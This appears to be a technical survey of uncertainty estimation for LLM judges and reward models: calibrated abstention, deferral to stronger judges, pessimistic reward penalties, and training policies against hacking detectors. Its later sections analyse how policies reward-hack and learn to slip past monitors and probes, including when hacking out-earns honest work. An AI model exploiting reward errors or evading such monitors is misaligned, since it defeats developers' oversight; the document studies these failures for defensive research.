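A judge may change its verdict when the two responses swap places. SCOPE therefore runs the judge on both orders and averages the probabilities for the same response. If the judge gives a response 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the verdict counts as doubtful. SCOPE then converts the average to an entropy, which ranks the cases in the same way. With Qwen 14B on MT-Bench, this separated correct from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 77.7%, compared with 70.4% for a single order and 60.0% for simulated annotators. The method requires two passes through the judge and access to its output probabilities.

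The calibration rule is also easier to satisfy. With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted calibration cases, a threshold passes if

$$k - \alpha n \le -1,$$

and SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that passes. At a 10% limit, that means ten cases with no errors or 60 with five, where Trust or Escalate needs 22 or 91. In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so an individual developer's threshold may exceed the limit. The proof also has a gap. It treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even after the threshold has been fitted to the calibration cases alone. The measured results are therefore better support for the method than the theorem. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, and it stayed below 10% even with only 50 calibration labels.

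Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE reached 54.3% coverage with Llama 70B on MT-Bench, compared with 17.1% for Trust or Escalate. SCOPE's looser guarantee accounts for part of this difference. They also ran Trust or Escalate without its cascade and with a vote count as its confidence score, which takes only three values and so leaves little choice of threshold. On JudgeBench, SCOPE accepted 2.3% of verdicts from Qwen 7B and 11.4% from Qwen 14B. These judges were right on about 60% of the pairs, so rejecting nearly all their verdicts was appropriate.

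SCOPE assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues show what happens when they don't, and the table gives the results for Qwen 32B with a 10% limit.

| Calibrated on | Tested on | Coverage | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | MT-Bench | 50.6% | 10.0% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 98.0% | 19.3% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 98.2% | 9.8% |

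RewardBench is easier for this judge than MT-Bench, so calibrating on it produced a very loose threshold. On MT-Bench, that threshold accepted almost every verdict, and the error rate was nearly twice the limit. Calibrating on MT-Bench instead was safe but rejected many good verdicts. Developers are more likely to make the dangerous mistake of calibrating on easy data, because labels for it are cheapest.

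Random mistakes in the calibration labels make SCOPE abstain more often. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced Llama 70B's coverage on MT-Bench from 54.8% to 2.2%, and only 2.2% of the remaining verdicts were wrong. If the judge and the raters consistently made the same mistakes, SCOPE would abstain less often, because those mistakes would count as correct verdicts and lower the measured error rate.

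### Choosing among many responses

Best-of-N requires choosing among many responses, not just two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this undermines the step-by-step search for a threshold, which relies on agreement rising with confidence. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. For Qwen 72B on Reddit summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs when there were five candidate responses and 34% when there were 20. The rate would be about 50% if confidence were unrelated to agreement.

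Their remedy has two stages. The first finds where the human favourite stands in the judge's ranking for each calibration case. If 90% of the favourites are in the top three, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three (ignoring a small correction for sample size). The second stage measures how far the judge's choice leads the next-best response on the shortlist. It accepts the choice if the lead exceeds a threshold, calibrated as in Trust or Escalate, and abstains otherwise. If the shortlist contains the human favourite in 90% of cases, and the choice is right in 90% of those cases, the overall target is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$.

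With ten candidates, Qwen 72B picked the human favourite in 52% of the Reddit cases when it had to answer them all. The two-stage method covered 64% of cases and met the 81% target in 95.8% of random splits. A single-stage method with the same kind of confidence score covered 50% of cases and met the target in 72.6% of splits. A two-stage cascade of Llama 8B, Llama 70B and GPT-OSS-120B covered 81% of cases.

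The guarantee requires each case to have a single human favourite. It also assumes that accepting only confident choices doesn't make the shortlist more likely to miss that favourite. Li and colleagues support this assumption with measurements, not a proof. They argue that good results on four datasets suggest the method applies widely, but they calibrated on each dataset separately, so a change of topic between calibration and use could still break the guarantee, as it did for SCOPE.

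### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reward model takes much less compute to run than a judge that reasons at length, so developers may want to use the judge only for difficult pairs. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,800 human comparisons. It reads both responses together and outputs a single score gap, which has no arbitrary constant for each prompt. They estimate epistemic uncertainty with a formula close to the one for the Bayesian linear head, and send pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to DeepSeek-R1.

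The table compares this with sending the same number of pairs at random. RM-Bench is the harder benchmark because it tests subtle errors and often presents the wrong answer in a more attractive style.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
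| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

On its own, the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while the judge, R1, scored 92.3% and 88.1%. Sending 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to R1 raised accuracy by 13.9 points, so R1 was about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs. It would have been about 11 points more accurate on the remaining pairs. The uncertainty estimate therefore selected pairs on which the judge helped more, but low uncertainty did not mean that the reward model was as accurate as the judge.

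Deferring some pairs to a second model can also be more accurate than using either model alone. On the chat part of RewardBench, the reward model alone scored 95.8% and R1 alone scored 95.5%, but sending R1 42.5% of all pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised the chat score to 98.3%. R1 must have corrected many of the reward model's mistakes there, and the routing must have kept R1 from pairs it would have judged wrongly.

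R1 takes longer on hard pairs, so calls chosen by uncertainty take more time than the same number chosen at random. Sending 24.1% of RewardBench to R1 took 540 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Even so, sending the most uncertain 9.2% took 245 seconds and gave better accuracy than sending a random 24.1%.

The benefit was much smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. With 18.3% of pairs sent to R1, the trained policy won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. It won 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were sent at random and 28.1% when none were sent. Sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, worse than sending none, even though R1 is the better judge. One explanation is that results vary by a point or two between training runs, which would make the 1.3-point advantage over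 random selection inconclusive.

### Where developers spend human labels

People are far slower than R1. In that training run, which used only about 20,000 prompts, the threshold that sent the most pairs to R1 sent 21,363. At one minute per pair, a person would need 356 hours, or about nine working weeks, to judge them, and policy training would have to wait for the answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest sending only the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their labels to the reward model's training data.

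*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a method developed largely at Microsoft, also directs human work to the training data. A language model first labels the better response in every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled response above the other one. Where the labelled response scores much lower, the method reverses the label automatically. People relabel pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the labelled response scores only somewhat lower or the two scores are close. The next reward model trains on these corrections and on the labels that looked reliable, and the process repeats. On two preference datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

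That result compares targeted labelling with labelling everything, so it doesn't show how much better targeting is than relabelling a random 6% to 7%. The method also assumes that the language model's easy labels are broadly right. If the language model made the same mistake on thousands of pairs, the reward model would learn the mistake and agree with the labels. *RLTHF* guards against this by asking the user to check a sample (less than 0.1% of the data) of the labels with the strongest agreement. This could reveal a widespread misunderstanding but would probably miss a narrower one.

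Published accounts from two developers also describe using people to improve the reward model's training data, instead of to check individual uncertain scores while a policy trains on them. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on responses unlike its training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human labels with labels from a group of language models. For each pair the language models judge, the prompt includes similar pairs labelled by people as examples.

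## Does penalising uncertainty reduce reward hacking?

While a policy trains, its reward model scores far more responses than people or a stronger judge could check. A developer can lower each score according to its uncertainty, which researchers call pessimism, instead of sending doubtful cases for review. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while the true quality of its responses stays flat or falls.

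### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

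The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and vary with the size and training data of the proxy. Best-of-N peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting quality at twice that value, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also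 fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth.

Ordinary noise can't explain why true reward falls as the proxy's score rises. Suppose the score is the sum of the true reward and noise, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A response that scores 4 then has an expected true reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true reward of 3. Selecting for a higher score would raise expected true reward by only half the increase in score, but would never lower it. A fall requires larger errors at high scores than this model allows, and an uncertainty penalty helps only if it is large on the responses with those errors.

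Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Even so, well-timed early stopping is a useful baseline that an uncertainty penalty should beat on true reward.

### Three ways to lower a doubtful score

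Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared two penalties with the plain average of an ensemble's scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance:

$$r_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

Here are the results for two responses with the same average, using $\lambda = 0.5$.

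| Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| 4.0, 0.5, 2.5, −0.5, 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.50 |

Taking the lowest score prevents overrating as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the response, and it requires no tuning. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a penalty weight $\lambda$ that works for one ensemble may be far too large for another. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) takes the lowest score from several linear outputs on one shared network, which uses less memory than separate reward models.

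Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the data. Let $\hat\theta$ be the reward model's output weights and $z$ the embedding of a response. The plausible weights are those with $\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le b$, where $M$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over all the training responses, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. If $g$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, the worst case is

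$$\min_\theta\, \theta^\top g = \hat\theta^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The AdvPO penalty is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because the same weights have to apply to every response. Suppose the policy writes two responses equally often, and an unfamiliar feature has the value +1 in one and −1 in the other. A wrong weight on that feature overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount. These errors cancel in the policy's average score, so the feature adds nothing to the AdvPO penalty if it also averages zero in the reference responses, whereas separate penalties would count it twice.

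However, $M$ sums over responses, not differences between compared responses, which can make a score look better supported than it is. Suppose there are 100 pairs of health summaries in which every summary contains formulas and one summary in each pair makes a crisp claim. The comparisons provide no evidence about whether formulas are good, because both summaries have them. The Bayesian linear head from earlier, which uses differences, would give the formulas feature an uncertainty of 1. With $M$ and $b = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.10. AdvPO's uncertainty therefore reflects whether a feature was common in the training data, even if no comparison tested its value.

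### One formula for several penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble penalties from a single formula. They replace the score with a probability distribution $p$ over possible rewards. An imaginary adversary then picks another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from $p$:

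$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest reward that $p$ allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's score. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, so

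$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, so there is no extra parameter to tune, though they note that the two could differ.

With a spread of $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$, or two and a half standard deviations. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so this penalty makes a response $e^{12.5} \approx 270{,}000$ times less likely than one with the same mean reward and no uncertainty.

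The number is this large because a random error $\varepsilon$ in the score multiplies the response's weight by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, this factor averages $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, which is again about 270,000, because rare large overestimates dominate the average. The penalty cancels this average exactly.

But the Gaussian version can go too far with a real ensemble. Five scores of 2.5, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5 have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

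| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

At the two smaller values of $\beta$, the Gaussian version gives a reward below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. With five models, the variance estimate also has a relative error of about 71%, so a penalty of 1.25 would typically be off by about 0.9.

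The mathematics doesn't settle whether uncertainty should lower a score. A Bayesian argument in the same paper leads to $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the score by $\sigma^2/2\beta$ in the Gaussian case. The argument for lowering it is that the policy acts somewhat like an adversary when it searches for high scores. The formula also takes $p$ as given, so if every reward model overrates the summary that says two drugs work equally well, $\sigma$ and the penalty are both small.

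Hahami and colleagues present theory without experiments. Other theoretical work from 2026 applies pessimism to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Earlier versions of this approach assumed that the reference policy generated the compared responses, or that the developer had a policy close to the one that did. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) drops that assumption, which often fails when developers use a public preference dataset.

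### Ensemble penalties against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In the main experiments, they trained five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on the same comparisons, using a different random seed for each. In some runs they flipped the labels on 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

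With best-of-N sampling, gold reward did not fall under either penalty, even at 12,500 samples. All three ways of combining the scores, including the plain average, beat a typical single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so averaging alone seems to provide much of the gain. The penalties made a clearer difference with noisy labels, where selecting by the plain average eventually lowered gold reward.

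In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty penalties reduced the fall in gold reward but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy without an uncertainty penalty needed a KL weight of 0.2 to stop the fall, and the policy then ended with a much lower gold reward. At every KL weight tested, both uncertainty penalties matched or beat the average result from a single proxy. This is good evidence that uncertainty penalties can do something a KL penalty can't, because Coste and colleagues tested a range of KL weights instead of one arbitrary setting.

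The variance penalty also changed what the policy learned to write. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on their average, but to only about 1.2 times when it trained with the penalty.

Still, the gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so its misjudgements counted as correct. The added label noise was random, whereas human raters may make the same mistake every time. Ensembles handle random errors better than repeated ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the ensemble's rewards did not prevent several hacks when the labels came from people.

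### Last-layer uncertainty and reference responses

Zhang and colleagues began with a similar experiment, using gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion. They set the KL weight to 0 to provoke severe hacking. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models was a less reliable sign of this gap, and using five models did not help. Ordinary training eventually lowered the gold reward, while AdvPO kept it high and the policy closer to its starting point. Because the comparison had no KL penalty, it shows only that AdvPO is better than no restraint.

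They then trained reward models on human preferences and used a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives wins and losses on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Assistant, wins–losses | Reddit, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalty per response vs ordinary training | 33.5%–27.0% | 50%–30% |
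| AdvPO vs ordinary training | 31.0%–20.0% | 75%–18% |
| AdvPO vs ordinary training with reference responses | 35.5%–25.0% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

AdvPO's 75% to 18% result on Reddit does not isolate the effect of penalising uncertainty, because the method also steers the policy towards reference responses, which were of high quality on that dataset. When ordinary training used the same references, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16, which could easily be chance with 100 posts. The separate penalty used no reference responses, so its 20-point lead over ordinary training is better evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself helped.

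The way Zhang and colleagues chose the final model may also have helped AdvPO. For ordinary training, they kept the version with the highest validation reward from the reward model, which may be the version that exploits the reward model most. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Stopping ordinary training when uncertainty starts to climb might therefore give some of the same benefit more simply. They also report results for only one KL weight in this experiment, so a stronger KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

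### A KL penalty that varies with uncertainty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the score alone and adjust the KL penalty. They multiply each response's log-ratio by the variance of its score, $\sigma^2$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Solving this under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

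$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-m(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $m(x)$ is whatever number makes them do so. (The published formula leaves out $m(x)$, which is correct only if all the responses to a prompt have the same variance.) Take $\beta = 1$ and a response that scores 1 point above $m(x)$. If its variance is 0.25, the new policy produces it 20 times as often as the old one. If its variance is 1, the frequency stays the same, and if its variance is 4, the frequency falls by about half.

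In simulations with 1,000 responses, the method reduced the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.12. The method therefore needs uncertainty that differs a lot between responses.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares 80 policies trained with a variance-aware method to 80 trained without it. One set of experiments used GPT-2, an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters to measure true reward. The average true reward was 0.34 with the variance-aware method and 0.31 without it, which isn't a significant difference. But the method reduced the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5%.

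Six other tests used a language-model judge, which gave each response a range of scores. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. This definition made the training reward right on average for every response, so the policy had no systematic error to exploit. These tests therefore measure resistance to noise more than resistance to reward hacking.

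The ordinary training runs used a KL weight of 1. If a judge's range for a response is 20 points wide, its variance is $20^2/12 \approx 33$, so the variance-aware method would give that response a KL weight of about 33. The steadier results might come simply from a stronger KL penalty. A constant KL weight equal to the average variance would have been a fairer comparison.

### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model

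Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a reward model (PURM) to output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The predicted preference is the average of the Bradley-Terry probability over the two resulting distributions. Their uncertainty measure is not $\sigma$ itself but the overlap between one response's distribution and those of other recent responses:

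$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{s^2}}\; e^{-\Delta^2/4s^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two means and $s^2$ is the sum of the two variances. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions far apart. The policy's reward is $\mu$ minus 10 times the average overlap.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with several kinds of reward model. To judge true response quality, they used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

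| Reward | Training step at the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak but hardly changed its height. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at step 640 would have done about as well, although finding that step requires an outside measure of quality. PURM's peak was 5.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model's. After ordinary training, the policy refused some harmless questions that the PURM-trained policy answered.

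This improvement probably does not come from avoiding unreliable scores. Suppose recent responses have a mean reward of 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A response that scores 1 has an overlap of 0.88 with them and loses 8.8 points. A response that the model wrongly scores at 6 has an overlap of 0.01 and loses only 0.1. The penalty therefore widens the overrated response's lead from 5 points to almost 14. Even if the overrated response had a standard deviation of 5, it would lose 4.4 points, half as much as the ordinary one.

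Sun and colleagues found that penalising the overlap worked better than penalising $\sigma$ directly. Without a penalty, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with a penalty weight of 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. These comparisons vary the uncertainty penalty but not the KL weight, so they don't show whether a well-tuned KL penalty would have done as well.

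Tests with checkable answers are valuable because a language-model judge may share the reward model's preferences. On school maths problems, selecting answers with the caution penalty was more accurate than using the reward score alone, even when each method used its best number of samples, N. The penalty therefore achieved more than limiting the number of samples could.

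## What happens when a policy is optimised against the detector?

Once a detector's penalty is part of the reward, a policy can gain from the detector's mistakes as well as the reward model's. Write a response's score as its true quality plus an error, $r = q + e$, and subtract a penalty $\lambda u$:

$$r - \lambda u = q + (e - \lambda u).$$

A policy can raise this total by writing better responses, or by writing responses on which the reward model makes a large error that the detector misses and so penalises only slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment and exploit the model's errors.

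### How often a search finds a missed error

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a policy's responses is a high-scoring error and a detector catches 95% of these errors, which would be excellent on a fixed test set. The detector misses the error in $0.001 \times 0.05$ of all responses, or 1 in 20,000. The probability that at least one missed error appears among $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-0.00005)^N$.

| Samples | Chance of at least one missed error |
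|---|---|
| 64 | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 5% |
| 65,536 | 96% |

If missed errors outscore all the good responses, best-of-N selects a missed error whenever the sample contains one, so the table also gives the chance that the final answer is a missed error. This assumption is plausible when the reward model's worst errors are much larger than the usual differences in quality. With smaller errors, a good response may still score highest. The search bound in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* grows much more slowly with N because it assumes that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian.

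The 95% detection rate also stops being useful. If the penalty pushes every detected error below the good responses, the only errors selected are ones the detector missed, so it catches 0% of the errors among the selected responses.

Reinforcement learning can make missed errors common even faster. If missed errors score 1 point above good responses and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises their odds relative to good responses by a factor of $e^{1/\beta} \approx 22{,}000$, from 1 in 20,000 to slightly better than even. A detector that missed 0.5% of errors instead of 5% would cut those odds tenfold, but scoring missed errors another 0.23 points higher would restore them, since $0.1 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$. Monitoring the KL divergence may give little warning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) observes that a policy can adopt something like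 a sycophantic tone with little effect on the KL divergence.

### Filtering only the final responses

If developers keep the detector out of training and use it only to check finished responses, training does not reward the policy for evading the detector. A rising share of flagged responses is then a fairly reliable warning.

But the policy still learns to exploit the reward model. If 40% of its responses end up as exploits and the filter still catches 95% of them, the filter blocks 38% of all responses and misses exploits amounting to another 2%. Users receive the remaining 62%, of which about 3% are exploits, compared with 0.005% before training. The share would be higher if the filter worked less well on the exploits that arise in training than on those in its test set. Developers can also reintroduce the selection problem accidentally. If they use the filter to choose the best of ten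 training runs, they weakly select for runs that it wrongly approves.

A filter can also block improvements. Suppose 1 response in 100 is of a new kind and much better than the rest. The chance that 64 samples include at least one is 47%, but if the detector blocks 90% of these responses as unfamiliar, the chance that one gets through is only 6%. People can still review the blocked responses and label the good ones. If the detector's penalty is part of the training reward instead, the policy stops writing such responses, so reviewers have none to find.

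### Putting the penalty into the training reward

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured what happens to detectors as a policy trains against them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on programming problems whose automatic tests had a loophole that let wrong programs earn full reward. The reward came from these tests instead of a learned reward model, but this setup gave them a reliable label for every response. One detector was a probe on the policy's own activations, and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge.

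With an ordinary penalty from either detector, most of the ten runs still ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping the true labels at random until 90% or 70% were correct. The simulated detectors did as well as the real ones or better, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training.

A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, so all that matters is which behaviour pays more on average. In these experiments, a program that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned 3, and a flag cost 3. The policy could honestly solve about 35% of the problems when hacking began. With random errors and 90% accuracy, the average rewards are

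$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

A real detector may flag only 5% of honest attempts, which raises the honest reward to 1.40. Hacking then yields more reward than honesty whenever the detector catches less than 70% of the hacks the policy currently writes. A catch rate measured on other hacks, or before training, doesn't show whether the detector falls below that threshold.

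Detection got much worse during training. In the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same runs, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. This would be expected if judges share errors, and it means a judge held back as an independent check may fail at the same time as the one in the reward. On a separate task, writing short biographies, a probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking spread.

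Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the changing mix of responses. A judge that catches 60% of hacks and clears 95% of honest answers is 77.5% accurate on an even mix. If every response is a hack, the same judge is 60% accurate, even though it is no worse at recognising either kind. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so measuring it throughout training would show whether the judge is also getting worse at telling hacks from honest answers.

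A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how reliable it would stay when policies were trained against it. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

The probe was also vulnerable because it read the policy's activations, which training can change along with the policy's text. A detector that reads a frozen reward model's activations avoids this weakness, since the policy can influence it only through the text it writes. But the policy's activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The policy first exploited blind spots that the probe had from the start, as the selection argument predicts.

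The penalty can be too weak or too strong. Light or infrequent penalties failed because hacking still earned more reward overall. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the detector's score, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs into returning only incorrect programs. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the shift in activations but not the hacking, and it had no benefit with judges.

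Even without a detector, the policy hacked in 60% of runs on easier problems, compared with all runs on the hard ones. The reward calculation may explain this. If the policy can honestly solve 60% of problems instead of 35%, the detector needs to catch only 45% of hacks, instead of 70%, for honest attempts to earn more reward than hacking.

A penalty can also be all or nothing. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) sets the reward to zero whenever an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, so an excellent unfamiliar result gets the same reward as a terrible one. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, zero might not be a penalty, because all the ordinary responses to a prompt could score below zero.

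*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an alternative to pessimism. The policy learns to produce the best responses under each plausible reward function, in proportion to how plausible that function is. On maths problems with an ensemble of noisy judges, this method was more robust than pessimistic ensembles. It should preserve more of the unusual responses than a penalty does, but it would also preserve an error that every plausible reward function favours.

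### Starting from a cautious policy

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting from a policy that stays close to familiar responses made reward hacking worse, though one might hope it would limit the damage. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preferences with three levels of $\beta$, where a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy further on the average score of three reward models and used accuracy on school maths problems as the true reward. They measured hacking by adding up how far the normalised reward-model score exceeded the normalised accuracy.

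| $\beta$ in the first stage | Cumulative hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The trend in hacking is weak evidence because the gap was negative for most of training, and the measure ignores negative values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap as the reward models overestimating performance, but by their definition it means the models underestimate it.

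The normalisation is also a problem because it divides each reward by its starting value plus a constant of about 0.00000012. If none of the first answers is correct, a later accuracy of 36% is normalised to about 3 million. The gap at the lowest $\beta$ swung to about −3 million, which suggests that this happened. Any correct answer at a later step would then reduce the measured hacking at that step to zero and make the least cautious policy look safest.

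The KL penalty in the second stage also rose with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies. Three results would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the paper's perfect rank correlation is weak evidence without repeated runs or more settings.

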